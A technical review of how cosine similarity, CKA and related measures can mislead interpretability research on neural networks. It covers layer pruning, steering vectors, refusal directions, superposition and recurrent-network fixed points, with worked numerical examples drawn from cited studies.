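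- classifies every input wrongly once someone removes that layer.

Their construction works only if later layers amplify the small change and some dimensions are irrelevant to the prediction. Other layers can then make large changes in those dimensions and get high scores without contributing anything.

Suppose the residual stream holds (10, 0, 0), and the model's answer depends only on the sign of the second entry. One layer changes the vector to (10, 0.1, 0), which gives a score (one minus the cosine similarity between the layer's input and output) of 0.00005. The next layer changes it to (10, 0.1, 10), for a score of 0.29. A third layer multiplies the second entry by 100, making it as large as the other two. The second layer has a much higher score than the first, even though only the first affects the answer.

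The theorem shows that such transformers exist, but not that training produces them. To test how often the problem arises in practice, Hinostroza and colleagues removed layers one at a time from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo and measured accuracy on ten datasets. They left out the first two and last two layers, which clearly matter, and compared the remaining 28 in each model. Removing OLMo's layer 16 cut accuracy by 66% on average and left the model no better than guessing on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

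If the score worked well, layers with higher scores would cause larger drops in accuracy, and the correlation between the score and the change in accuracy would be close to −1. The table shows the results. The squared correlation is the share of the variation in the change in accuracy that a straight-line fit to the score accounts for.

| Model | Correlation | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | −0.46 | 21% |
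| Mistral | −0.23 | 5% |
| OLMo | −0.15 | 2% |

All three correlations have the expected sign, so the score carries some information, but in Mistral and OLMo it is very little.

They also ranked the 28 layers by score and by actual drop in accuracy. The two ranks differed in 93.8% of cases, but an exact match is a strict test, since a random ordering would misplace 27 of 28 layers on average, or 96.4%. The share of all cases that were substantial errors, 53.6%, is more informative, though it depends on where one draws the line between small and large errors.

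Poor rankings of layers can lead to wrong conclusions about how models work. Gromov and colleagues pruned layers from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 according to cosine similarity. As they removed layers, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, initially stayed stable, but it fell immediately on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. They concluded that reasoning depends on the deeper layers more than factual recall does.

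Hinostroza and colleagues saw a similar pattern in LLaMA-3-8B when they pruned by cosine. When they instead removed the layers whose removal reduced performance least on the task's training set, HellaSwag accuracy stayed above 75% with 22% of the layers gone, and GSM8K accuracy fell little with two gone. The immediate collapse was therefore at least partly due to removing the wrong layers. The model could still lose fewer layers on GSM8K than on HellaSwag before accuracy dropped, so tasks may well differ in how many layers they need. The experiments also used different models, and Gromov and colleagues removed contiguous groups of layers rather than one at a time. When Hinostroza and colleagues compared the two procedures, some of the differences shrank, but the choice of score still mattered.

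The second conclusion to change was He et al.'s argument, based on cosine similarity, that the same layers matter for every task. OLMo's block 14 is one counterexample, because it matters for mathematics but hardly for programming. Mistral's block 23 is another, because removing it improves accuracy on MathInstruct by about 25% and lowers it on CodeAlpaca by about 6%. A score that averages over tokens without reference to the correct answers could not distinguish a harmful layer from a useful one.

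Cosine similarity works better as a quick way to choose which layers to prune. It scores every layer in one pass through the data, whereas measuring accuracy takes one pass for each layer. When Hinostroza and colleagues pruned a quarter of LLaMA-3-8B, the cosine method took about 9 minutes and the accuracy-based method took 4.6 hours. The full model averaged 70.0% across eight benchmarks, compared with 65.0% after accuracy-based pruning and 60.1% after cosine pruning, which beat most of the other methods tested. The cosine method's average stayed near 60% whatever data they used to compute the scores, while the accuracy-based method's fell to 50.2% when they used only C4, a collection of web text.

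Further training after pruning removes most of the difference. With a quarter of the layers removed, the two methods scored 59.6% and 60.5% on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, and even random removal was competitive. With half removed, they scored 31.2% and 42.2%. Good results after retraining are therefore weak evidence that the removed layers did nothing in the original model.

Researchers still infer redundancy from high cosine similarity. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (Shao, Wang and Fang, September 2026) divides the layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct into stages and labels late reasoning layers "idle" where the cosine between adjacent layers exceeds 95%, on the grounds that such layers add little new information. The label may often be roughly right, since several pruning studies have found that models tolerate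 the loss of later-middle layers. But average scores can hide larger losses on individual benchmarks, as with the cosine-pruned LLaMA-3-8B above, which lost 10 points on average and 21 on MMLU.

A dominant dimension could also push a layer over the 95% threshold. In the 768-dimensional example, if the dominant dimension has a mean of 150 and a layer replaces all the other values with unrelated ones, the cosine between input and output is still about 22,500/23,268, or 0.97. Shao and colleagues used the last token, where extreme values are probably rarer than at the first, so a dominant dimension may not have affected their results. Calculating how much each dimension contributes to the cosine would show whether it did.

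### Directions

Dominant dimensions can also distort comparisons between directions. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, studied how six language models represent negation in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. For each language, they took pairs of sentences that differ only in negation, subtracted the activations of the affirmative sentence from those of the negated one, and averaged the differences. Adding this direction during translation can make the translation negative, and subtracting it can remove a negation.

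The average cosine between a model's directions for different languages varied across Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, almost entirely because of one dimension in each Gemma model. In Gemma-3-4B, the average was 0.960, which suggests almost identical directions, but one dimension held 86% to 93% of each direction's squared length. When Nguyen and colleagues set that dimension to zero, the average fell to 0.643. In Gemma-3-12B, it fell from 0.965 to 0.673. In Gemma-3-1B, it rose from 0.540 to 0.642, because the dominant dimension contributed unevenly across languages. The Qwen and Llama models had no comparable dimension, and their averages, between 0.66 and 0.68, changed by at most 0.002.

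Centring the activations would not have solved this, because subtracting one sentence's activations from another's already cancels any shared offset. The large value must therefore reflect a difference between negated and affirmative sentences. Nguyen and colleagues found the problem by ranking dimensions by size.

They also tested whether the dominant dimension mattered for behaviour. Removing it from the directions changed the rate of successful flips by less than one percentage point on average in each Gemma model. However, they then rescaled each direction to its original length, which in Gemma-3-4B multiplied the values in the remaining dimensions by roughly 2.6 to 3.7. The other dimensions are therefore enough to flip negation, but this amplification could have hidden a small contribution from the removed dimension.

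A corrected cosine still doesn't determine how well a direction transfers between languages. In Gemma-3-4B, the corrected cosine averaged 0.64, and the English direction removed negation in at least 88% of cases in the other three languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average was slightly higher at 0.66, but the French direction removed negation in only 43% of English, 61% of Vietnamese and 49% of Chinese sentences.

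A cosine of 0 is open to misreading too. Two directions at right angles may seem to represent separate mechanisms. At a single layer this is partly true: if r · v = 0, then ablating v leaves the component along r unchanged, since

r · (x − (x · v)v) = r · x

Later layers can make one direction affect another even when the two are at right angles. Suppose the activations are (2, 1) and the next layer adds the first entry, if positive, to the second, giving (2, 3). Ablating the direction (1, 0) before that layer changes the activations to (0, 1), and the layer then leaves them unchanged. The ablation therefore reduces the layer's output along (0, 1) from 3 to 1.

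In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) constructed a second refusal direction at a right angle to a known one. Ablating either direction changed how strongly the other appeared in later layers. These changes came from the network's own computation, because the ablation itself cannot alter a perpendicular component.

They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions λ and μ are representationally independent over a set of layers if, at every layer l in the set,

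cos(x_l, λ) = cos(x_l with μ ablated, λ)

and the same holds with λ and μ exchanged. Here "with μ ablated" means that one removes μ at every layer and lets the network compute the next layer from the altered activations. The criterion therefore covers indirect effects that a right angle between the directions leaves out. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for directions that meet it approximately and found several that influence refusal but barely affect one another's presence in the activations. They take this as evidence that refusal involves more than one mechanism.

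Because the criterion uses cosines, changes in the vector's length also affect it. If x = (3, 4), its cosine with (0, 1) is 0.8. Ablating (1, 0) gives (0, 4), whose cosine with (0, 1) is 1, although the component along (0, 1) is 4 in both cases. The distortion is small if the ablated direction accounts for little of the vector's length, as is common in a space with thousands of dimensions. Comparing the components x · λ instead of the cosines would avoid the distortion.

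### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They usually compute it as Nguyen and colleagues did, by averaging the differences between activations for contrasting prompts. Even if adding the vector makes a model more polite, the vector may not be the model's representation of politeness.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a steering vector cannot be identified from its effect on behaviour, because many different vectors can have the same effect. Adding a small vector αv to the activations changes the model's output scores by approximately αJv, where the matrix J records how sensitive each output is to each activation dimension. If Jv₀ = 0 for some nonzero vector v₀, then v and v + v₀ have approximately the same effect. For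 example, with two dimensions, one output and J = (1, 0), the vectors (1, 5) and (1, −5) both change the output by 1, but their cosine similarity is −24/26, or about −0.92.

They tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they built one vector from average differences and another from the direction of greatest variance in the activations. The cosine similarity between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but classifiers gave similar trait scores to texts generated with each. The average scores always differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations, and a difference under 0.2 is conventionally considered negligible.

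This supports a weaker claim than the title suggests. A politeness classifier doesn't measure most of what a text says, so it can miss changes that show up in the model's raw output scores. In Qwen, adding a perpendicular vector of the same length as the steering vector moved those scores by 41 for formality and 118 for truthfulness, compared with 44 and 113 for steering. In Llama, the perpendicular vector moved them 54% to 84% as much as steering did. The perpendicular vectors clearly did not lie in a space that has no effect on the output.

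Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that adding a perpendicular vector changed the output less than replacing the steering vector with a random one of equal length, with ratios from 0.47 to 0.73. But the addition changes the intervention by only one vector length, while the replacement changes it by about √2 lengths, because a random vector is nearly perpendicular to the steering vector. If the model responded equally to all directions, the ratio would be about 1/√2, or 0.71. Qwen's ratios are close to this, from 0.67 to 0.73, so they are not evidence that the model is insensitive to some directions. Llama's are lower, from 0.47 to 0.68, which fits a weaker response to random directions than to the steering vector.

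The proof also needs a single v₀ that J sends to zero for every prompt, but J changes from prompt to prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath used the directions in which activations vary little to estimate the size of the space that doesn't affect the output. They acknowledge that they did not verify that these directions have no effect on it. In one of their tests, perpendicular additions also changed truthfulness and agreeableness scores by about 0.7 standard deviations on familiar kinds of prompt, which they attribute to noisy classifiers.

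Steering with vectors that point in quite different directions can produce similar scores for a trait, so successful steering does not show that any one of them is the model's representation of that trait. For the same reason, a low cosine between two steering vectors is weak evidence that they affect a trait differently.

Cosine similarity has a better record when it compares a steering vector with the activation differences that were averaged to make it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Joschka Braun, 2025) examined why steering works for some behaviours and fails for others, using Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 datasets about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Higher cosines between each training pair's difference and the dataset's steering vector predicted more reliable steering.

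If the activation differences for two training pairs are (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), the steering vector is their average, (1, 0), and each difference has a cosine of 0.995 with it. If the differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3), the steering vector is the same, but the cosines are only 0.32. In the second case, most of the difference between contrasting prompts is in another direction and varies from pair to pair, so adding the same vector to every input poorly approximates the change that the prompts produce. Joschka Braun also found that steering was more reliable when the activations for positive and negative examples were well separated along the steering vector.

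The two results are compatible. Agreement among training pairs, which can be measured before running any steering experiment, helps to predict whether a given vector will work consistently. It doesn't show that the vector is the only one that works. In the thesis itself, seven ways of wording the training prompts gave vectors that pointed in distinct directions but performed similarly.

The prediction is based on one model and one family of datasets, and a correlation across datasets does not guarantee success for a particular behaviour. A dominant dimension like the one in Gemma-3-4B could also make training pairs seem to agree even when they disagree in most other dimensions.

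### Checking a cosine before relying on it

1. **Centre the activations.** Subtract an average taken over a broad set of inputs, and leave out the first token position before averaging over tokens. When comparing a layer's input with its output, subtract the same vector from both. If each loses its own average, a layer that adds one fixed vector to every token will seem to do nothing.
2. **Inspect the contribution of each dimension.** Calculate u_i v_i / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) for every dimension and sort the results by size. If a few dimensions supply most of the cosine, report it with and without them, or standardise and report both versions.
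3. **Compare with random pairs.** For tokens, use random tokens from the same layer and similar positions. For directions, random vectors are a minimum: their cosines typically deviate from 0 by about 1/√d. Directions computed after shuffling the labels of the training prompts are a harder test, because they keep the dominant dimensions of the real activations.
4. **Ablate.** Remove the layer, dimension or direction and measure the model's performance on every task that the claim covers. For two supposedly independent directions, ablate each and measure the other in later layers. An ablation can mislead too, for instance by giving later layers inputs unlike any they met in training, so include a random removal of the same size.

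## Comparing whole layers with CKA

Linear CKA is itself a cosine similarity, so large values can dominate it too. It compares two tables of dot products. If X holds a layer's centred activations for n inputs, the n by n table K = XXᵀ contains the dot product of every pair of inputs, and L = YYᵀ does the same for a second layer. As Yamins and Nayebi point out, CKA is the cosine between the two tables, with each treated as one long vector:

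CKA(X, Y) = Σ K_ij L_ij / (√Σ K_ij² · √Σ L_ij²)

The CKA score is near 1 if the same pairs of inputs are similar in both layers, but pairs with large dot products affect the score much more than pairs with small ones.

The same score can be written in terms of principal components. Let λ_i be the variance of X along its i-th component, and let u_i list the positions of the n inputs along that component, scaled to length 1. Let μ_j and w_j be the same quantities for Y. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, use this form:

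CKA(X, Y) = Σ_i Σ_j λ_i μ_j (u_i · w_j)² / (√Σ λ_i² · √Σ μ_j²)

Each pair of components adds to the score according to how well they match, weighted by the product of their variances.

### What a score near 1 can leave out

Suppose Y is a copy of X from which someone has deleted everything except the top k principal components. Its components are then the first k components of X, with the same variances. The dot product u_i · w_j is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise, so the numerator shrinks to λ₁² + … + λ_k². One factor in the denominator is the square root of this same sum, which leaves

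CKA(X, Y) = √[(λ₁² + … + λ_k²) / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²)]

A layer could have one eigenvalue of 10 and a hundred of 0.1. The hundred small components hold half of the variance, since 100 × 0.1 = 10. But CKA depends on the squared eigenvalues, which add up to only 1 for the small components, compared with 100 for the large one. Deleting all hundred small components therefore gives a layer whose CKA with the original is √(100/101), or about 0.995, even if each of them encoded a separate property that the network depends on.

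Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tried this on the last layer of BERT, which has 768 components. They deleted components starting with the smallest, and after each step they trained a linear probe to classify sentences as positive or negative in sentiment. They counted a deletion as detectable once it changed a score by more than the typical difference between two BERT models trained from different random weights. The table shows how much they had to delete to reach that point. PWCCA is a version of CCA that weights directions by how much of the layer's activity they account for.

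| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then (80% at the start, 50% by chance) |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |

CKA gives small components much less weight than Procrustes distance does. A component with a tenth of the standard deviation of another counts for about a hundredth as much in the squared Procrustes distance and a ten-thousandth as much in the sums that make up CKA. In the example with 101 components, after scaling both layers to the same total variance, the squared Procrustes distance between the layer before and after the deletion is 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 2.

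The experiment shows that CKA can stay close to 1 when most of the decodable information about a property has been removed. It doesn't show that BERT uses the deleted components, because it measured only what a probe could decode.

Discounting small components also helps, because those components probably contain much of the noise from different random starting weights. Ding and colleagues found that, by CKA, layer 7 of one BERT model was closer to layer 7 of another than to layers 4 or 10 of its own network. By PWCCA, the two seventh layers were further apart than layer 7 was from any other layer in the same network. CKA therefore works reasonably well for finding which layers correspond, but poorly for showing that two layers have no important differences.

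### Networks that score high and behave differently

Networks that have learned quite different things can also get high CKA scores. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, compared an image network that had learned to classify the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset with one that had memorised random labels for the same photographs and one that was untrained. CKA between their early layers was fairly high, although the layers' filters looked drastically different and linear probes showed that the layers were not equally useful. The scores were probably high because early layers stay close to the image, so photographs with similar pixels remain similar under almost any filter.

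In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) looked for a comparable mismatch in language models. Huh and colleagues had proposed in 2024 that different models develop similar representations as they grow because they converge on the same statistical model of reality. Usama and Chang reasoned that models' representations should then be most alike on the problems the models solve. They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions to 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and computed CKA at the last prompt token for all 91 pairs.

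| What they compared | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| Problems that at most 4 of the 14 models solved | 0.897 |
| Problems that at least 10 models solved | 0.830 |
| Pairs of models on problems where their answers differed | 0.951 |
| Pairs of models on problems where their answers agreed | 0.906 |
| Layers before the "decision" | 0.875 |
| Layers after it | 0.274 |
| Trained models | 0.612 |
| Untrained models | 0.864 |

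Models were more alike on problems where they failed and on problems where they disagreed. The first pattern also appears with mutual k-nearest neighbours (mKNN), the average share of each input's nearest neighbours that two models have in common, which was 0.645 on hard problems and 0.584 on easy ones. The gap in CKA was also about the same when Usama and Chang included two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters.

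However, the pattern held clearly in only two of the four subjects. It almost vanished for common sense, where the gap was 0.007, and it reversed for mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work alike. They call this a post-hoc explanation that needs independent testing.

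The drop in CKA after the "decision" is harder to interpret. Usama and Chang placed the decision at the first layer where a linear probe predicted better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Elsewhere they report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, so the size of the drop seems to depend heavily on how one divides and averages the layers.

They also tested whether models use the information they share. A probe trained to predict one model's correctness predicted another's with 66% accuracy, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions that the probe relied on changed 1.5% of answers on the only five problems that every model had solved, and 5.5% on a larger set of 224 problems.

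Usama and Chang conclude that the shared information plays almost no part in producing answers. Their test supports this for information about correctness, at least in the linear form they removed. But a model can answer correctly without using an internal signal that its answer is correct, so the test provides little evidence about the rest of the shared geometry.

The untrained models are the strongest reason for caution about high scores. They had learned nothing, so their average CKA of 0.864 must come from the architecture and the inputs. A score of 0.8 between two trained models is therefore not, on its own, evidence that training led them to the same representation.

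### Networks that score low and do the same job

CKA can also fall almost to zero when nothing that matters to the output has changed. Davari and colleagues proved this for a simple change, in which some inputs' activations move and the rest stay where they are. Start with centred activations X. Leave a share ρ of the inputs in place and move all the others a distance c in one direction v. As c grows, CKA between the original and the altered activations approaches

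ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖² / E‖x‖² × √PR

Here m is the average activation vector of the unmoved inputs, E‖x‖² is the average squared length over all inputs, and PR is the participation ratio of X.

The principal-component formula explains why there is a limit. When c is very large, the altered activations have practically only one component, which separates moved inputs from unmoved ones. The score then depends only on how strongly the original layer separated the two groups.

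Suppose a tenth of the inputs stay in place, the ratio of squared lengths is 0.2 and the participation ratio is 25. The limit is then (0.1/0.9) × 0.2 × 5, or about 0.11. A single outlier can lower the limit even further. If one input of average length moves away from 9,999 others in the same layer, the limit is about 5/9,999, or 0.0005, although the other inputs haven't moved relative to one another.

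Such a shift has no effect on the next layer if that layer's weights are orthogonal to v and it receives the activations directly. In a normalised residual stream, a large shift would lengthen the activation vector, and normalisation would then shrink its other components.

Davari and colleagues illustrated the theorem with two clouds of 10,000 points, each drawn from a 1,000-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. The centres of the cubes were 1.1 apart, so a plane could separate the clouds. They moved one cloud away in a random direction, which preserved its internal arrangement and kept the clouds apart. CKA soon fell below 0.2, and the theorem gives a limit of about 0.11 for this case. Versions of CKA that use a distance-based similarity instead of the dot product also fell, except for one that responds only to very close neighbours, which makes it less informative.

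They then recorded the last hidden layer's activations for 10,000 images in a network trained on CIFAR-10. They moved the activations for one class in a direction that didn't cross the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and altered activations fell towards 0, yet a single linear classifier labelled more than 90% of the images correctly both before and after the move. Moving the activation for a single image had a similar effect, but only when it was moved much farther.

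Researchers often map the CKA between every pair of layers in a network and interpret the patterns. Such a map can also be a training target. Davari and colleagues took a network with 85.9% test accuracy and retrained it to match a map they chose, while keeping its outputs close to the original ones.

| Target for the map | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| First and last layers similar | 85.4% |
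| All layers similar | 85.5% |
| All layers dissimilar | 85.4% |
| Pictures, including a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot | 85.3% to 85.7% |

In the network whose layers had all become similar, part of one class had moved far from the other images in the last hidden layer. This is the kind of shift that the theorem describes, although nobody had specified how the network should match the target.

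The retrained networks had new weights, so equal accuracy doesn't prove that they computed their answers the same way as before. The experiment does show that a network's accuracy places few limits on its CKA map. The shifted activations are stronger evidence that CKA can be low without any relevant change, because the same classifier works before and after the shift.

Davari and colleagues say that some of these changes may never arise in many applications, so they don't mean to cast doubt on CKA in general or on earlier work that used it. They advise particular caution when the procedure that produced a model is unknown or uncontrolled, as with many downloaded pretrained models. They also recommend using several similarity measures together.

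### A few inputs can decide the score

Ordinary training sometimes produces a small group of inputs that dominates CKA. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith found the first signs of this in ResNets, a family of image networks with residual connections. As they made the networks wider or deeper, a large square appeared in the CKA maps where consecutive layers had very similar activations. They called this the block structure. Smaller networks also developed it when trained on less data, so it depends on a network's size relative to its training data.

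The layers inside the block shared a first principal component that accounted for most of the variance. When one component dominates both layers, CKA reduces to (u₁ · w₁)², the squared cosine between the two first components. Removing the shared component from the activations almost eliminated the block.

The layers in the block seemed redundant, and some evidence supported this. Linear probes for the image class improved little from layer to layer within the block. Removing groups of layers from the middle stage of the network had little effect on test accuracy, unlike in networks without a block. But the layers still applied nonlinear transformations to their inputs. Networks trained from different random weights also had very dissimilar activations in their blocks, which is puzzling if the shared component reflects something the task requires.

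The same three researchers found the explanation two years later, in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022). Most images had small values along the first component, but a few had values orders of magnitude larger than the median. In one network these dominant images all had blue backgrounds, and in another, trained from different random weights, they had white ones. A plain blue image activated the first network's layers even more strongly than the photographs did, while a plain white image had much less effect.

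Leaving out the most dominant 10% of images before computing CKA made the block disappear in all three networks examined. In one of them, leaving out 1% was enough.

The dominant images can raise the score between layers of the same network and lower it between layers of different networks. Suppose two layers each represent 1,000 inputs as vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another. If both layers stretch input 1 to length 100, its dot product with itself becomes 10,000 in each layer and supplies nearly all of the score. The layers would then score close to 1 even if they arranged the other 999 inputs quite differently. If the first layer stretches input 1 and the second stretches input 2, CKA falls to about 0.0002, although the dot products among the other 998 inputs are the same in both layers.

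Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith removed the block without reducing accuracy by adding a training penalty that applied whenever the first principal component explained more than 20% of a layer's variance. Randomly altering the colours of the training images also weakened the block. The penalty and some other training methods that weakened or removed the block made networks trained from different random initial weights more similar. Part of the earlier dissimilarity between networks therefore came from differences in which background colour each network happened to respond to.

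They studied large networks trained on small image datasets and say that language models need separate study. Massive activations in language models could plausibly have a similar effect. These are extreme values that occur on a few tokens and stay almost constant across the middle layers, so they could make those layers look nearly identical when CKA is computed over all tokens. In both cases, researchers can check for this by sorting the inputs by the length of their centred activation vectors and recomputing CKA without the longest 1%, then without the longest 10%.

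### Recurrent networks with the same fixed points

For some small networks, researchers can work out how the network solves its task and compare this with the similarity score. A recurrent network is a useful case. It processes a sequence step by step and keeps an internal state h, which it updates from each new input x:

h_t = F(h_(t−1), x_t)

A fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged while the input is constant. If nearby states move towards it, the fixed point is stable, and the network can use it as a memory.

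In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 recurrent networks on each of three tasks, using four architectures and two activation functions (ReLU, and tanh, a smooth curve that levels off at both ends). In one task, the network received three streams of occasional +1 and −1 signals and had to remember the latest signal in each. A representative network stored the eight possible combinations as stable fixed points arranged like the corners of a cube, with unstable fixed points between them that directed the state from one corner to another.

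They first compared the networks with SVCCA, which keeps the largest principal components and then applies CCA. The networks grouped by architecture and activation function, and CKA gave similar results. They then drew each network's fixed points as a graph, with links showing how likely the state was to move from one point to another. By this measure, networks with different architectures were very similar. A researcher who saw only the SVCCA and CKA scores might have concluded that each architecture had found its own solution.

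The scores also mixed the effects of training with those of architecture. On a task that required adding up one of two noisy signals, a trained and an untrained network could score as more similar than two trained networks with different activation functions.

The shared mechanism has limits. For the memory task, Maheswaranathan and colleagues excluded the networks that didn't have the most common number of fixed points (fewer than 10%). In the adding task, the fixed points differed somewhat between activation functions, and some architectures spread the running total over many more dimensions than others.

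Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, show that recurrent networks can have a low CKA because they solve a task differently or because they share a solution but differ in activity unrelated to the task. They wanted to train networks that solved a task differently from an existing one, so they added a penalty for similarity. CKA would have been a poor choice of penalty because a network could reduce it by keeping the old solution in a few dimensions and filling the others with unrelated activity.

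The formula for deleted components also applies here, because deleting the added activity recovers the old network. If the old solution varies equally along three dimensions and the new network adds 297 unrelated dimensions with the same variance, CKA between the two networks is √(3/300), or 0.1, even though the mechanism is unchanged.

Qian and Pehlevan instead penalised how well the new network's activity could predict the old network's activity by linear regression. A network can't avoid this penalty by adding irrelevant activity to the old solution, because it would still predict the old activity perfectly. The resulting networks used different solutions. In the adding task, they tracked the total through oscillating activity rather than along a line of fixed points. CKA could be low both for these networks and for ones that only add irrelevant activity, so researchers need something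 like a fixed-point analysis to tell them apart.

### The same features in superposition

A layer can represent more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. Two networks can then represent the same features in different directions and have a lower CKA score as a result.

Suppose two layers each represent four features with two neurons. Only one feature is active at a time. All four are active equally often and at the same strength, and each is positive as often as it is negative. The first layer gives features 1 to 4 the directions 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°, and the second layer swaps the directions of features 2 and 3. In both layers, the direction of the activation vector is enough to tell which feature is active and with which sign. Yet CKA between the layers is only 0.75.

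Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, derived the general result. Let z be a list of n features and let each network turn it into m activations, y = Az, with m smaller than n. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then for many inputs

CKA ≈ Tr(G_a G_b) / √(Tr(G_a²) Tr(G_b²))

where G = AᵀA contains the dot products between the directions of the features, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The features themselves have dropped out of the formula, so the score depends only on how each network arranges them. In the example, Tr(G_a G_b) is 6 and both terms in the denominator are 8, which gives 0.75.

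If the two networks' feature directions are random and independent, the expected score for m neurons and n features is about m/(m + n), or roughly m/n when n is much larger than m. Two networks that each represent the same 1,000 features with 100 neurons would score about 0.09. The features may still be recoverable, because compressed sensing theory guarantees exact recovery if few enough of them are active at once.

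Superposition can reverse the ranking of which networks are more similar. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, some pairs of networks that shared only part of their features scored higher than a pair with identical features, because the pair with identical features had compressed them more. This matters for claims that larger models are more alike. Larger models may score higher because they share more features, or only because they have enough neurons to compress the same features less.

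These results depend on how differently real networks arrange their features. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, tested this in small networks that had to compress 64 features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Two networks trained from different random initial weights arranged their shared features so differently that almost every neuron's best match in the other network had a correlation below 0.5.

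They then trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few directions from a large learned set, to separate the features again. They measured similarity by matching individual units rather than by CKA. The score rose sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons but fell for those with 8, perhaps because the two networks had few features in common. The score also rose in the deep layers of image networks and in comparisons between image networks and human brain recordings.

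Liu and colleagues report a similar result for pretrained image models. For most pairs of models and layers, one model's autoencoder features predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. This is weaker evidence than the simulations because the autoencoders may have had an advantage. They had twice as many features as the layer had neurons, and they were trained partly to reconstruct each model's activations from the other's features. The theory also assumes that features are uncorrelated and that the two networks arrange them in unrelated ways. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real features occur together and that networks with similar designs may arrange them alike, which would reduce the loss of similarity.

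### How neurons divide the work

The CKA between a layer's activations and a rotated copy of them is always 1, even if the rotation changes what every neuron responds to. Suppose one neuron responds only to cats and another only to dogs, so that a cat gives the activations (1, 0) and a dog gives (0, 1). A rotation by 45° turns these into (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The second neuron now responds equally to both animals, but the dot products between activation vectors, from which CKA is computed, are unchanged. CKA therefore ignores differences in what individual neurons respond to, even though these differences usually matter when a ReLU follows.

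In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) tested whether such differences go unnoticed in practice. The decoding side of a layer, in their terms, is how inputs are arranged by the neurons' responses to them, and the encoding side is how neurons are arranged by the inputs they respond to. CKA compares only the decoding side.

They trained 40 small networks to recognise handwritten digits, 20 in the usual way and 20 with an extra term in the training objective that pushed neurons to specialise in single digits. Both groups classified about 98.5% of digits correctly.

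| Measurement | Ordinary networks | Networks with specialised neurons |
|---|---|---|
| CKA with ordinary networks | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Similarity in how neurons are organised | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% |

The measure in the second row compares the distances between neurons' response patterns in two networks. It fell by almost half, while CKA did not change. In the specialised networks, neurons that preferred the same digit were more strongly connected to one another.

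Bertram and colleagues trained the networks to differ in organisation, so that difference was expected. The result on blurred digits is more informative because it concerns behaviour, but the difference is less than four percentage points. The researchers did not use ablation to test which neurons the networks relied on, and they don't claim that their measure identifies the circuits that cause a network's behaviour.

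They also found that, in recordings from the retina and visual cortex of mice, CKA between a sample of only 5% of the neurons and the whole recorded population was close to its maximum, even when they chose the sample at random. Samples concentrated in a few groups of similar neurons scored nearly as high as samples spread across all the groups. The accuracy of a classifier that labels each input according to its nearest neighbours did sometimes differ between the two kinds of sample. In one set of recordings from the visual cortex, it was 80% for the spread-out sample and 20% for the concentrated one.

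## Effective dimensionality and variance explained

Like CKA, the participation ratio gives little weight to directions in which activations vary little. If the ratio is 20, the 20 leading principal components typically hold 70% to 80% of the variance, according to a result that Chun and colleagues cite. Researchers call this share the variance explained, and they often study only the leading components needed to reach a target share.

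People infer from effective dimensionality and variance explained that high-variance directions are the important ones, that a layer with few effective dimensions does something simple, and that a representation with more dimensions is better.

### High variance and importance

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that answers two yes-or-no questions about a list of binary inputs. One answer is a linear function of the inputs (the easy feature) and the other is highly nonlinear (the hard feature). The network answered both questions perfectly on new inputs. Its output layer computes both answers in the same way, from weighted sums of the last hidden layer's activations. Yet the easy feature accounted for more than 50% of the variance in that layer, and the hard feature for only about 5%.

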